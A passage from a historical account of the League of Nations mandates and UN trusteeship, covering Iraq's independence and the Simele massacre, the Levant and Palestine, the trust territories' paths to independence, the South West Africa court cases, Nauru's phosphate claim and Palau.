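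A confidential memorandum by King Faisal from about this time suggests how weak the assumption about public peace was. He estimated that the people of Iraq had more than 100,000 rifles and the government 15,000. He also wrote that there was not yet an Iraqi people, only groups without a common national feeling. Sunni Arabs held most of the senior posts, though they were perhaps a fifth of the population and Shia Arabs were more than half. This was close to the danger Rappard had described, of a capable minority governing everyone else.

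The Commission also examined the treaty with Britain. It found some of the terms "somewhat unusual" but decided that they did not explicitly infringe Iraq's independence. That reading proved generous in 1941, when British forces used their position under the treaty to defeat the Iraqi army and reoccupy the country after a coup had brought to power a government friendly to Germany.

The Council still had to agree, and Italy, which had a permanent seat, wanted something in return, mainly oil. Italian investors had a large share in the British Oil Development Company, a rival of the Iraq Petroleum Company, and in 1932 Iraq granted British Oil Development a concession west of the Tigris. Theodoli, the Commission's Italian chairman, had meanwhile pressed for Iraq to recruit foreign judges from countries other than Britain. Rappard saw advantages in keeping the British judges, but a majority supported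 the chairman. Neither the oil nor the judges' nationality was relevant to whether Iraqis could govern themselves.

In January 1932 the League Council agreed in principle to end the mandate for Iraq. That May Iraq signed a declaration guaranteeing the rights of minorities. Under it, minorities could petition the League, and any Council member could bring a breach to the Council's attention. The Assembly admitted Iraq to the League on 3 October 1932, and the mandate ended the same day.

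### Simele

Ten months later the Iraqi army massacred Assyrians. Their young patriarch, Mar Shimun, had demanded that the government recognise his civil as well as religious authority over his people, and the government had detained him in Baghdad. In July 1933 several hundred armed Assyrian men crossed into Syria, hoping to settle there, but the French would not let them stay. When they returned across the Tigris in early August, they fought the Iraqi troops waiting at the frontier, and men died on both sides.

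The army, commanded in the north by Bakr Sidqi, then attacked Assyrians who had taken no part in the fighting. On 11 August soldiers killed about 300 people in the village of Simele, where families from the surrounding district had gathered for safety near the police post. Nearly all the dead were unarmed men. Tribesmen and villagers looted dozens of other Assyrian settlements. British officials estimated that 600 Assyrians died that month, while Assyrian estimates are 3,000 or more. Crowds in Mosul and Baghdad welcomed the troops home as heroes.

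The guarantees of 1932 did not protect the victims. The patriarch petitioned the League, and Iraq's delegates expressed regret to the Council, but Iraq did not punish the officers responsible. Britain discouraged an outside inquiry, which it feared would provoke more attacks and weaken the Iraqi government. The Council instead set up a committee to find the Assyrians a home elsewhere. After plans to settle them in Brazil and British Guiana failed, about 9,000 of them settled on the Khabur river in Syria, which was still under a French mandate.

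The massacre at Simele proved Rappard right about the minorities, and showed that the "moral responsibility" Britain had accepted committed it to very little. It is weaker evidence that Iraq should have stayed under mandate. Britain had helped to make the Assyrians hated by using them as soldiers, and after more than ten years in charge it had not settled their future. South Africa and France had also killed people they were supposed to protect, among the Bondelswarts and in Damascus, and had kept their mandates. If a massacre of civilians proves a government unfit to rule, they were unfit too. A longer mandate might have delayed the attack, but it is not clear that anything Britain proposed to do with more time would have prevented it.

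### Syria, Lebanon and Transjordan

France's representative, de Caix, told the Commission in June 1931 that his government also meant to replace its mandate with treaties. Rappard could find nothing in that year's report on Syria to justify the change and, according to Bentwich's summary, feared that emancipation would now come before political maturity. Rappard said that Iraq had a single administration and longer experience of parliamentary government, while France had divided its territory into several states. De Caix answered that it would be morally difficult to refuse Syria what the League allowed Iraq.

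France took much longer to leave. The Syrian parliament opposed a treaty in 1933 because France wanted to keep the Druze and Alawite districts out of the new state. After a general strike early in 1936 and the election of a left-wing government in Paris, the two sides agreed on a treaty that September. Syria would absorb both districts and join the League within three years, and France would get a 25-year alliance and two air bases. France agreed to similar terms with Lebanon in November. The Syrian and Lebanese parliaments ratified their treaties, but the French parliament never did. French conservatives and army officers did not want to give up a position in the eastern Mediterranean as war approached.

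Syria also lost the district of Alexandretta, on its north-western coast, because of the threat of war. Turks were the largest community there, at about two fifths of the population. Turkey objected to an independent Syria ruling them, and France wanted Turkish friendship against Germany and Italy. In 1938 France let Turkish troops in, and an election gave Turks 22 of the 40 seats in a local assembly. France ceded the district to Turkey in June 1939, although Article 4 of its mandate made it responsible for ensuring that no part of Syria passed to a foreign power. Syria could not stop France, its guardian, from giving away Syrian territory to serve France's own defence.

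In 1941 British and Free French forces took Syria and Lebanon from Vichy France, which was collaborating with Germany. The Free French proclaimed both countries independent but insisted that the mandate remained in force until the two countries signed treaties with France. Nationalists won elections in 1943. When the Lebanese parliament removed all mention of the mandate from the constitution that November, the French arrested the president and most of the cabinet. Protests and a British ultimatum forced France to release them eleven days later.

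France landed more troops in May 1945 and again demanded a treaty protecting its bases and other interests. Fighting broke out in several Syrian cities, and from 29 May French forces shelled and bombed Damascus, including the parliament building. They killed at least 400 people, and some estimates are much higher. Winston Churchill, now prime minister, ordered British troops to intervene, and the French returned to their barracks. By then Syria and Lebanon were attending the conference that founded the United Nations. The last foreign troops left Syria in April 1946 and Lebanon that December.

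No commission ever tested either country against the five conditions. France lost control because the inhabitants resisted and because a stronger ally had an army there and its own interests in the region.

Transjordan's mandate ended by agreement with Britain. Britain had excluded the territory from the provisions on the Jewish national home in 1922 and governed it through Emir Abdullah, Faisal's brother. In March 1946 Britain recognised Transjordan as independent in return for an alliance and military bases. It went on paying for the army, which a British officer commanded. At its last session that April, the League's Assembly welcomed the end of the mandates for Syria, Lebanon and Transjordan, which it no longer had the power to prevent.

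### Palestine: two peoples and one test

The Commission's conditions required a government fit to rule a whole territory and its population. In Palestine, Arabs and Jews disagreed about who that population was and what it was entitled to decide. Britain's duty to establish a Jewish national home conflicted with its duty to develop self-government, and Bentwich notes that the Commission had observed in 1930 that the mandate set no time limit for either. If Britain delayed self-government until the national home was secure, Arabs would remain wards for a reason unrelated to their fitness.

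In a memorandum of December 1930, the Arab Executive Committee demanded an end to the mandate and the Balfour Declaration, a government responsible to an elected council, and a halt to Jewish immigration and to sales of Arab land. Arabs argued that Article 22 had recognised them as a nation, and that Iraqis, who were no better prepared, were about to become independent. Palacios reported to the League of Nations that the central demands were incompatible with the mandate. He acknowledged the force of some of the arguments but thought a separate examination unnecessary.

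The Jewish case also rested on a promise, which the mandate repeated in detail. Zionists argued that the Jews were a people with a historic home in Palestine and nowhere else to govern themselves. Jews in Palestine already had an elected assembly, schools, a health service and trade unions, so judged by their working institutions, they too were ready to govern themselves. After the Nazis took power in Germany in 1933, immigration became a matter of survival for many Jews, and an Arab majority in control of the border could have kept them out.

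In October 1930 the British government issued a statement on Palestine that pointed towards limits on Jewish immigration and land purchases, but in February 1931 the prime minister largely withdrew it in a letter to the Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann. The Commission said it had followed these changes "not without some uneasiness". Between 1922 and 1936 the Jewish share of the population grew from about 11 per cent to nearly 30 per cent. In April 1936 Arabs began a general strike that grew into a revolt lasting until 1939.

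A British royal commission under Lord Peel concluded in July 1937 that the Palestine mandate was unworkable and proposed partition. A Jewish state would take Galilee and much of the coastal plain, about a fifth of the country. Most of the rest would join Transjordan, and Britain would keep Jerusalem and a corridor to the sea. The plan envisaged moving as many as 225,000 Arabs out of the Jewish state, by compulsion if necessary. In considering Arab assurances that Jews would be safe as a minority, the commission recalled what had happened to the Assyrians in Iraq despite explicit guarantees.

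The Arab leadership rejected the partition plan because it would give away land where Arabs were the majority. The Zionist Congress rejected the proposed borders but agreed to negotiate. The Permanent Mandates Commission was willing to consider partition, but it opposed immediately creating two independent states and said both would need a further period of political apprenticeship. Six years earlier, it had agreed to end the Iraq mandate largely on Britain's assurances. In 1938 another British inquiry found partition impracticable, and the government dropped it.

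In a White Paper of May 1939, Britain instead proposed a single independent state within ten years. Britain would restrict land sales and admit 75,000 more Jewish immigrants over five years, after which further Jewish immigration would require Arab consent. The Jewish Agency called the plan a breach of the mandate at the moment when Jews most needed a refuge. Arab leaders objected that Britain could postpone independence if relations between the communities were poor, which would let the Jews block it by refusing to cooperate.

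The Commission examined the White Paper in June 1939. All seven members present agreed that the policy did not match their earlier interpretation of the mandate. Four of them, including Rappard, Orts and Dannevig, could not say that it conformed to the mandate. The other three, from Britain, France and Portugal, thought that circumstances could justify it if the Council did not object. War broke out before the Council could consider it, so Britain enforced the limits on immigration without the League's approval.

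Germany murdered about six million Jews during the war, and afterwards many survivors in Europe's displaced persons camps wanted to go to Palestine. Britain kept its limits on Jewish immigration and turned back their ships. Jewish armed groups attacked British forces, and by 1947 Britain had some 100,000 soldiers and police there. It could not find a settlement that both Arabs and Jews would accept, and in February 1947 it referred the question to the United Nations.

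On 29 November 1947 the UN General Assembly voted 33 to 13, with ten abstentions, to recommend partitioning Palestine into Arab and Jewish states, with Jerusalem under international administration. The Jewish Agency accepted the plan, but Arab leaders rejected it, arguing that the United Nations had no right to divide a country against the wishes of its majority. Jews were about a third of the population and owned about 7 per cent of the land, and the plan gave their state more than half of the territory.

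Fighting between the communities began at once. Britain declined to enforce the plan because the two sides had not both accepted it, and would not share control with the UN commission that was supposed to take over. When its mandate ended at midnight on 14 May 1948, Britain handed power to no successor government. Jewish leaders had declared the State of Israel that afternoon, and armies from neighbouring Arab states invaded the next day. During the war about 700,000 Palestinian Arabs fled or were driven from their homes by Jewish and later Israeli forces. The Arab state in the partition plan never came into being.

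## United Nations trusteeship and the last territories, 1945 to 1994

In 1945 the founders of the United Nations replaced the mandates with an international trusteeship system, and the League dissolved itself in April 1946. Ten of the remaining mandates became "trust territories", and Italy's former colony of Somaliland later became the eleventh. Most of the mandatories stayed on under the title of "administering authority", but the United States took over the Pacific islands from Japan. South Africa refused to place South West Africa under trusteeship.

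### What the Charter changed

Article 76 of the United Nations Charter set the same aim for every trust territory: "progressive development towards self-government or independence". The League had never promised this to the peoples of Tanganyika and Nauru. The word "or" was a compromise, because Britain and France had wanted to promise only self-government. The choice would depend on each territory's circumstances and on the "freely expressed wishes" of its people. Article 76 set no date and did not specify who would decide that a territory was ready.

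The administering states kept a good deal of control. A territory could enter the system only if the state governing it agreed and accepted the terms. The League had banned military bases in the B and C mandates, but the Charter allowed an administering authority to use a territory's facilities and volunteers for international security. A trusteeship agreement could also make a territory a "strategic area", supervised by the Security Council instead of the General Assembly. Each of the Council's five permanent members could veto its decisions.

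The Trusteeship Council took over the Commission's work. Its members were governments rather than independent experts. Under the United Nations Charter, half of them administered trust territories and half did not. Proposals needed a majority, so a tied vote defeated them. When a man from the French Cameroons asked the Council to reconsider its refusal to hear him, the vote was six to six, and he got no hearing.

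Unlike the Commission, the Council could hear petitioners in person and send missions to the territories. Ralph Bunche, who had studied French Togoland under its mandate, helped design the new system, as Pedersen recounts in *Conclusion* (2015), the last chapter of her history of the mandates.

The Trusteeship Council's powers to send visiting missions and hear petitioners were both limited. The United Nations' *Article 87*, a record of the Council's practice in 1955 and 1956, describes missions of four people, two from administering states and two from others. A mission visited each region about every three years, at times agreed with the administering authority. The 1956 mission to the Pacific lasted 105 days, including 35 in New Guinea and 13 in Western Samoa. Over the same two years, the Council received fourteen requests for hearings and granted six. Petitioners could also speak to a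 committee of the General Assembly, where former colonies had more votes.

| Trust territory | Administering authority | End of trusteeship | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Togoland | Britain | March 1957 | Part of Ghana |
| French Cameroons | France | January 1960 | Cameroon |
| French Togoland | France | April 1960 | Togo |
| Somaliland | Italy | July 1960 | Somalia, in union with British Somaliland |
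| British Cameroons | Britain | June and October 1961 | North to Nigeria, south to Cameroon |
| Tanganyika | Britain | December 1961 | Tanganyika, part of Tanzania from 1964 |
| Western Samoa | New Zealand | January 1962 | Western Samoa |
| Ruanda-Urundi | Belgium | July 1962 | Rwanda and Burundi |
| Nauru | Australia, jointly with Britain and New Zealand | January 1968 | Nauru |
| New Guinea | Australia | September 1975 | Part of Papua New Guinea |
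| Pacific Islands | United States | December 1990, and October 1994 for Palau | Three states in free association with the United States, and one US commonwealth |

### Somaliland's ten years

Somaliland was the only trust territory to start with a date for independence. Italy had lost it to British forces in 1941, and the victors could not agree what to do with it, so the question went to the General Assembly. Mohamed Trunji follows the bargaining there in *The United Nations and the Somali Question*. In May 1949 Britain and Italy proposed an Italian trusteeship with no end date. The plan failed in the Assembly by a single vote, that of Haiti's delegate.

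The Assembly's political committee heard Somalis argue for and against Italy's return. Abdullahi Issa, of the Somali Youth League, opposed any return, saying the Italians had seized land and forced people to work on it. He wanted independence after at most ten years under the United Nations itself. The Conferenza Somala, a group of parties whose delegation Italy financed, asked for thirty years of Italian trusteeship, though it later dropped that figure. Sir Zafrullah Khan of Pakistan said that fifty years of Italian rule had not prepared Somalis for independence at all, and wondered whether fifty more would bring them any closer.

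In November 1949 the Assembly gave Italy the trusteeship for ten years. The American proposal would have allowed an extension with the words "unless the General Assembly should subsequently decide otherwise", but the Philippines had them deleted. Trunji concludes that the Assembly chose ten years because it was politically acceptable, not because anyone had shown that Somalis would be ready by then.

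The ten years ran from 2 December 1950, when the Assembly approved the agreement. In 1953 a speaker in the UN Trusteeship Council noted that the "fateful day" was only seven years and five months away. The Assembly asked for regular reports on every other territory's progress towards self-government but exempted Somaliland, because the agreement had already settled the question. Somalis still had many complaints, and 704 of the 2,624 petitions that the Council dealt with under its ordinary procedure up to August 1956 concerned them.

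Italy held elections for a legislature in Somalia in 1956, and Abdullahi Issa, who had opposed Italy's return, became prime minister. In August 1959 the legislature voted 65 to none to ask for independence before the deadline. Cebe-Habersky, principal secretary of the UN council that advised Italy in Mogadishu, described the motion in *Extract from a Report dated 7 September 1959* (1959) as a manoeuvre by the government to avoid looking less patriotic than its rivals. An Italian minister answered the request by saying that Italy would gladly leave early, once there was a constitution and the two countries had defined their future relations. Cebe-Habersky noted that the second condition did not seem to be a requirement for independence. Somalia became independent on 1 July 1960, five months early.

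Because of the deadline, Italy could not extend its rule by judging Somalis unready, and debate turned to what Italy still had to do before independence. The deadline could not ensure that Italy did this well, and the border with Ethiopia was still in dispute at independence. Tortolini (2020), in *The Trust Territory of Somaliland, 1950-1960*, argues that the United Nations relied on experienced Italian administrators, some of them former fascist officers, and ignored the structure of Somali society. In her view, this continued colonialism and failed to establish democratic institutions.

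### Tanganyika

Britain refused to set a date for the independence of Tanganyika, the most populous trust territory. In 1951 it evicted about 3,000 Meru people from their land in the north to make room for European ranches. The Meru sent Kirilo Japhet to New York, where he described the eviction to the United Nations in 1952. The Meru did not get the land back. Under the League, Japhet could only have petitioned in writing, through the government that had carried out the eviction.

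In 1954 a visiting mission suggested that Tanganyika could govern itself within twenty to twenty-five years. Britain objected to any timetable. Julius Nyerere, a schoolteacher who had just founded the Tanganyika African National Union, flew to New York in March 1955 to support the mission's view. He also asked for an assurance that Tanganyika would become a mainly African state. Africans were about 98 per cent of the population, but Britain had given Africans, Asians and Europeans equal numbers of non-government seats in the legislature.

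In Tanganyika's elections of 1958 and 1959, Britain required each voter to choose one candidate of each race. Nyerere's party backed sympathetic Asians and Europeans and won nearly everywhere. British ministers and governors still had about 1970 in mind for independence, but came to fear that delay would cause a revolt they could not contain. Tanganyika became independent in December 1961.

Trusteeship gave Nyerere an audience abroad and made Britain defend its plans every year. But it probably brought Tanganyika's independence forward by less than this history suggests, because Uganda, a neighbouring British territory that was never under trusteeship, became independent only ten months later.

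### Ruanda-Urundi

Belgium's territory consisted of two old kingdoms, Rwanda and Burundi. In each, Hutu, Tutsi and Twa shared a language and a religion, and the names reflected descent, occupation and status. A family could sometimes move from one group to another. The division existed before Belgian rule, and Tutsi already dominated the Rwandan court, but Belgium made such moves much harder.

Belgian officials believed that Tutsi were a superior race of born rulers. From the late 1920s they replaced Hutu chiefs in Rwanda with Tutsi, and in the 1930s they issued identity papers that recorded each person's group. Children inherited the label from their fathers. By 1959 Tutsi held 549 of Rwanda's 559 posts of sub-chief, although Hutu were more than four fifths of the population. Chiefs also enforced Belgium's demands for labour and taxes, so Hutu often directed their resentment of Belgian rule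 at them.

In the 1950s UN missions pressed Belgium to introduce elections in Rwanda. Nine educated Hutu published a manifesto in 1957, shortly before one of these missions arrived, demanding an end to the Tutsi monopoly of office. They wanted to keep the ethnic labels on identity papers so that nobody could hide the imbalance. Tutsi leaders around the king wanted the Belgians to leave quickly. Belgian officials, who had relied on the Tutsi for thirty years, began to favour the Hutu.

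In November 1959 an attack on a Hutu sub-chief set off violence across Rwanda. Hutu crowds burned Tutsi homes, the king's supporters killed Hutu leaders, and several hundred people died. Colonel Guy Logiest, whom Belgium sent to restore order, replaced about half the Tutsi chiefs and sub-chiefs with Hutu. The Hutu party Parmehutu won the local elections of 1960.

In December 1960, the General Assembly asked Belgium to postpone national elections and work for reconciliation. Hutu leaders in Rwanda declared a republic the next month anyway, with Belgian help. A UN commission led by Max Dorsinville of Haiti concluded that one oppressive regime had replaced another. In September 1961, the UN observed a vote in which about four fifths of voters rejected the monarchy and Parmehutu, a Hutu party, won 35 of 44 seats in the legislature.

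In Burundi, a party led by the king's son, Louis Rwagasore, won 58 of 64 seats with support from both Hutu and Tutsi. A gunman hired by his political rivals killed him less than a month later. The United Nations had hoped for a single state, but Rwanda and Burundi became independent separately on 1 July 1962. By then well over 100,000 Tutsi had fled Rwanda. After some of them invaded in December 1963, Rwandan officials and local militias killed about 10,000 Tutsi.

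The Trusteeship Council had visited the territory every three years since 1948 and had read Belgium's reports. It correctly treated elections as the remedy for minority rule. But elections do little to protect a minority whose members the state has already identified individually, and the United Nations had no forces there that could have protected them.

### Votes in Togoland and the Cameroons

Britain and France had divided the German colonies of Togoland and Kamerun in the First World War, and many people wanted each one reunited. The border in Togoland ran through the country of the Ewe, who also lived in the neighbouring British Gold Coast. Sylvanus Olympio, a businessman from French Togoland, put their case to the Trusteeship Council in 1947 as one of its first petitioners.

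Britain planned to join its part of Togoland to the Gold Coast, which was about to become independent as Ghana. In 1955 a visiting mission collected more than 200,000 messages about the plan, most of them slogans, and passed on fewer than 100 as petitions. In the plebiscite of May 1956, which did not offer union with French Togoland, 58 per cent chose union with the Gold Coast. Most voters in the Ewe south chose to stay separate, but the United Nations counted the territory as a whole.

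France held its own referendum in French Togoland that October. Voters could choose between autonomy under France and continued trusteeship, and they chose autonomy. The General Assembly declined to end the trusteeship on that basis and insisted on a UN-supervised election. Olympio's party won that election in 1958, and he led Togo to independence in 1960.

An administering authority could still silence its critics, as France did in the French Cameroons. Ruben Um Nyobè, leader of the Union of the Peoples of Cameroon, told a committee of the General Assembly in 1952 that his party wanted independence and reunification. France banned the party after riots in May 1955. A UN mission that arrived that autumn refused to accept messages sent through the banned organisations.

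About 35,000 messages went on to New York. Australia and India sorted them for the Council, found 629 specific personal complaints and recommended treating 506 of these as petitions. The Council voted seven to five against hearing three organisations because France had declared them illegal. Its letters to such groups were returned as undeliverable. In effect, a government could stop a group from petitioning by outlawing it. Um Nyobè's supporters turned to guerrilla war, and French troops killed him in 1958. The next year, the Assembly agreed to end the trusteeship without the new elections his party demanded.

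The British Cameroons held plebiscites in February 1961. Voters could choose to join Nigeria or Cameroon, but not separate independence. The north chose Nigeria with about 60 per cent of the vote, and the south chose Cameroon with about 70 per cent. Fifteen months earlier, the north had been offered a choice between joining Nigeria and deciding later, and had voted to decide later. These votes gave the inhabitants a real say, which King and Crane's petitions had not given the Syrians. But the United Nations and the administering powers wrote the questions and decided whose votes would be counted together.

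### Resolution 1514

Sixteen African states joined the United Nations in the autumn of 1960, changing the makeup of the General Assembly. On 14 December the Assembly adopted a Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had proposed the subject, and 43 African and Asian states sponsored the text. According to *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 1514*, 89 states voted for it and none against. Nine abstained, among them Britain, France, Belgium, Australia and the United States, all of which had administered trust territories.

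Paragraph 3 of the declaration (UN General Assembly, 1960) addresses the fitness test directly, stating that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". A pretext is a false reason, so on a narrow reading a guardian could still argue that its concern was sincere. Paragraph 5 rules out that argument by requiring "immediate steps" to transfer all powers to the peoples of trust territories and other colonies, "without any conditions or reservations".

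The Commission's five conditions of 1931 required, among other things, that a government be able to keep order, fund itself and do justice. Under Resolution 1514, a people's right to independence depended on whether they wanted it, not on whether they met such conditions. This removed a serious conflict of interest, because the guardian had always been the main source of evidence on whether its ward was ready. But it also meant that nobody had to check how a new government would treat its minorities, and the resolution required no guarantees like those Iraq had given.

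Events in the Belgian Congo sharpened the disagreement. The colony became independent in June 1960, and within two weeks its army had mutinied and its richest province had seceded. Defenders of slower change saw this as the result of Belgium leaving too soon. Their opponents could reply that Belgium had ruled the Congo for half a century and produced fewer than twenty African university graduates, so there was little reason to expect that more time under the same guardian would prepare it for independence.

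Paragraph 6 condemned any attempt to break up a country's territory. This settled which group would exercise the right, but it did so by keeping borders that colonial powers had mostly drawn. The Ewe remained divided between Ghana and Togo.

As an Assembly resolution, the declaration was not binding. New Zealand, which voted for it, was already preparing Western Samoa for independence. Samoan leaders had petitioned for self-government soon after the war, and New Zealand's relations with them had improved after it made peace with the Mau. In a plebiscite in May 1961, about 85 per cent voted for independence, which followed on 1 January 1962.

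Australia moved more slowly in New Guinea, where many highland communities had first met outsiders only in the 1930s. In 1962 a mission under the British diplomat Sir Hugh Foot urged Australia to create an elected parliament of about a hundred members there. Australia held the first general elections in 1964 but did not grant independence until 1975, fifteen years after the declaration. By then it governed New Guinea together with its own colony of Papua, and the two became a single state.

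### South West Africa: the guardian who would not leave

South Africa had wanted to annex South West Africa since 1919. In 1946 Smuts, again prime minister, asked the General Assembly to approve the annexation. His government reported that it had consulted the African population through meetings with chiefs and headmen, and that 208,850 people were in favour and 33,520 against. There was no secret ballot. Herero leaders objected and asked Michael Scott, an English clergyman, to carry their petitions to New York, because South Africa would not let them travel. The Assembly refused.

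South Africa then refused to negotiate a trusteeship agreement. In 1947 it promised to keep sending reports, but the new National Party government, which was introducing apartheid, stopped them in 1949. The government also gave the territory's white voters seats in the South African parliament. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's court, for an advisory opinion.

South Africa argued that the mandate had ended with the League. In private law, a mandate ends when whoever gave it no longer exists. The International Court of Justice held in *International Status of South-West Africa* (1950) that the League's mandates shared only a name with those in private law. The mandate existed for the inhabitants and for humanity in general, so South Africa's duties continued after the League was gone. The judges added that South Africa's authority over the territory also rested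 on the mandate and would have lapsed with it.

The harder question was whether South Africa now had to report to the United Nations, since nobody had expressly transferred the League's powers. The Court found by twelve votes to two that it did. It reasoned that supervision was an important part of the original arrangement, that the need for it remained, and that the General Assembly could do a similar job. Article 80 of the Charter also preserved the existing rights of peoples until a trusteeship agreement replaced them, and the Court held that those rights would have no real protection without supervision. South Africa had weakened its case by telling both organisations in 1946 that its obligations continued.

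Jacques van Wyk, a South African judge in a later case, objected to treating the League and the United Nations as equivalent. According to a summary by AALCO, an Asian-African legal organisation, he argued that the League had relied on independent experts and unanimous decisions, while the United Nations relied on government delegates and majority votes. South Africa had therefore agreed to milder supervision. The Court had tried to address this concern in 1950 by ruling that the Assembly's supervision should not go beyond the League's.

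The Court also held unanimously that South Africa could not change the territory's status alone. But by eight votes to six it held that South Africa had no duty to accept trusteeship, because the Charter provides for trusteeship by agreement, and an agreement needs consent. In December 1955 the Assembly asked whether it could hear petitioners from the territory in person, which the League had never formally done. In the International Court of Justice's *Admissibility of Hearings by the Committee on South West Africa* (1956), a majority said it could, reasoning that the League Council had the power to do so.

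Advisory opinions do not bind states, and South Africa ignored these. But the mandate allowed any League member to sue over its interpretation, which could lead to a binding judgment. In November 1960 two former members, Ethiopia and Liberia, sued South Africa, accusing it of failing to promote the inhabitants' well-being, particularly by practising apartheid. In 1962 the Court accepted jurisdiction by eight votes to seven.

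In 1966 the International Court of Justice rejected Ethiopia and Liberia's claims without deciding whether South Africa had broken the mandate. Illness, a death and the absence of Judge Zafrullah Khan had changed the balance among the judges since the court's 1962 ruling. They split seven to seven, and the Australian president, Sir Percy Spender, used his casting vote to reject the claims.

The International Court of Justice's *South-West Africa Cases (Second Phase)* (1966) distinguished two kinds of clause in the mandate. "Special interests" clauses gave individual League members rights of their own, such as access for missionaries. "Conduct" clauses set out how the mandatory had to treat the inhabitants, and it owed those duties to the League as a whole. Ethiopia and Liberia had sued only over conduct, so the majority held that they had no legal right to a ruling. The 1962 decision, it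 said, had allowed their case to proceed but had not established that right.

The two states replied that someone had to be able to enforce the trust, since the League could not overrule a mandatory that used its vote to block a decision. The majority answered that international duties often had no legal means of enforcement. It held that the sacred trust was a moral ideal that created legal rights only as far as the texts gave it legal form. It also held that international law did not let a state sue in the public interest, and that the Court could not invent such a right just because the result without it was unwelcome.

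The Court's reasoning fits the drafting of 1919, when the Allies gave the inhabitants no access to the Court and wanted gentle supervision. It meant that a mandatory could be sued over a missionary's visa but not over its treatment of the people it governed. Many Asian and African governments were furious. At a meeting of AALCO, Iraq's delegate called the judgment a decision against freedom, justice and peace.

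In October 1966 the General Assembly declared that South Africa had failed to meet its obligations and ended its mandate over South West Africa. The UN General Assembly's *Question of South West Africa* (1966) records 114 votes in favour. According to South African History Online's *UN ends SA mandate over South West Africa*, only South Africa and Portugal voted against the resolution, while Britain, France and Malawi abstained. The Assembly placed the territory under direct UN responsibility and later renamed it Namibia. South Africa rejected the decision and remained in the territory.

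In 1970 the Security Council declared South Africa's presence in Namibia illegal and asked the International Court of Justice what this meant for other states. In *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), the Court found by thirteen votes to two that South Africa had to withdraw immediately, and by eleven votes to four that other UN members had to treat its acts concerning Namibia as invalid and avoid dealings that implied recognition.

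The International Court of Justice treated the mandate as a kind of treaty, and under general law one side may end a treaty when the other commits a serious breach. The League's texts did not mention revocation, but the Court held that this silence did not exclude such a basic right. It also read the texts in light of fifty years of later legal change and found "little doubt" that the ultimate aim of the sacred trust was self-determination and independence. This went well beyond the text of a C mandate, which promised neither. The British judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice dissented, arguing that the League had never had power to revoke a mandate without the mandatory's consent, so the United Nations could not have inherited one.

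The war began in August 1966, less than six weeks after the failed court case, when the South West Africa People's Organisation (SWAPO) first fought South African police. South Africa built up a large army in the north and attacked SWAPO bases in Angola. In May 1978 its forces killed about 600 people at Cassinga, which South Africa called a military base and SWAPO called a refugee camp. The General Assembly had recognised SWAPO in 1976 as the "sole and authentic" representative of the Namibian people, before any election had tested that claim. In the 1980s SWAPO imprisoned and tortured hundreds of its own members as suspected spies.

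The Security Council approved a plan for UN-supervised elections in Namibia in 1978. South Africa and the United States then made it depend on the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola, and the plan stalled for ten years. A damaging military stalemate, economic sanctions and the easing of the Cold War led to an agreement in December 1988. In November 1989 about 97 per cent of registered voters voted, and SWAPO won 57 per cent of the vote. Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990.

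The Court's opinions helped prevent other states from accepting an annexation of Namibia and kept its independence from becoming South Africa's decision alone, but they did not force South Africa to leave. The war killed perhaps 20,000 people or more.

### Nauru: the guardian who profited

Nauru is a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres, and much of it was once high-grade phosphate, used to make fertiliser. In 1919 Britain, Australia and New Zealand agreed to run the mines through a joint body, the British Phosphate Commissioners, which sold the phosphate to farmers in the three countries at roughly the cost of production. The same governments held the mandate, owned the mines and represented the customers. A higher price would have meant more money for Nauruans but more expensive fertiliser for voters at home.

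Nauruans received royalties, at first of only a few pence a ton, and mining revenue paid for the administration. Mining removed the soil and left coral pinnacles on which almost nothing could grow. By the 1960s about a third of the island was in this state. A UN mission said in 1962 that the countries that had benefited from cheap phosphate had a strong obligation to help. Australia offered to resettle the islanders off the coast of Queensland, but they refused because they would have ceased to be a separate people.

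Under their head chief, Hammer DeRoburt, the Nauruans instead bought the mining business for about 21 million Australian dollars and became independent in January 1968. They asked the three governments to restore the land mined before the handover. The governments refused, and in 1989 Nauru sued Australia in the World Court.

Australia raised several objections, and in June 1992 the Court rejected most of them. It found that Nauru had not clearly given up its claim when it bought the mines. The dispute was well known when the General Assembly ended the trusteeship without settling it, so ending the trusteeship did not release Australia. The Court also found that Nauru had not waited too long to bring the case, because it had raised the matter repeatedly since independence.

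Australia's best argument was that a judgment would also determine the responsibility of Britain and New Zealand, which had not joined the case. The Court will not decide a case if it must first rule on the conduct of a state that is not a party. It held by nine votes to four that this rule did not apply, because it could judge Australia's responsibility without first judging that of the other two. It excluded only a late claim to part of the Phosphate Commissioners' overseas assets.

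Australia settled in August 1993, before the Court decided whether the mining had breached the trust. It agreed to pay 107 million Australian dollars, about half of it over twenty years, and Britain and New Zealand later contributed 12 million each. Nauru came closer than any other ward to demanding an account from its guardian, as an English ward could on coming of age. It could bring the case only because it had become a state, and no Nauruan could have done so while Australia still governed the island.

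### The Pacific islands and Palau

The United States captured Japan's mandated islands in the war and wanted to keep bases there. In 1947 the islands became the only strategic trust territory, so the Security Council supervised them and the United States could veto any decision. Between 1946 and 1958 the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands. It moved the people of Bikini off their atoll, and in March 1954 fallout from the largest test burned and sickened people on Rongelap.

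The Marshallese petitioned the United Nations that spring to stop the tests, or make them safer if they had to continue. The Trusteeship Council accepted American assurances, and the tests went on for four more years. The Charter had put international peace and security first among the aims of trusteeship, and the United States could argue that its weapons served that aim.

In the 1970s and 1980s the territory split into four parts. The Northern Mariana Islands voted in 1975 to become an American commonwealth. The Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia chose "free association", which gave them self-government and American money while the United States kept control of defence. The Security Council ended the trusteeship for these three in December 1990.

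Palau, with about 15,000 people, took longer because of its constitution. A clause its voters adopted in 1979 banned nuclear weapons unless three quarters of those voting in a referendum approved them. The United States would not accept a free-association agreement that restricted its ships and aircraft, so the agreement needed the same three-quarters approval. In seven votes between 1983 and 1990, support ranged from about 60 to 73 per cent, short of that threshold each time.

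In 1992 Palauans amended the constitution so that a simple majority could approve the agreement, and the following year 68 per cent voted for it. Opponents argued that years of pressure and dependence on American money had worn the voters down. Supporters replied that a minority had blocked the majority's wishes for a decade. Palau became independent on 1 October 1994, and the Trusteeship Council, with no territories left to supervise, suspended its work a month later.

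## How far the promised self-government arrived

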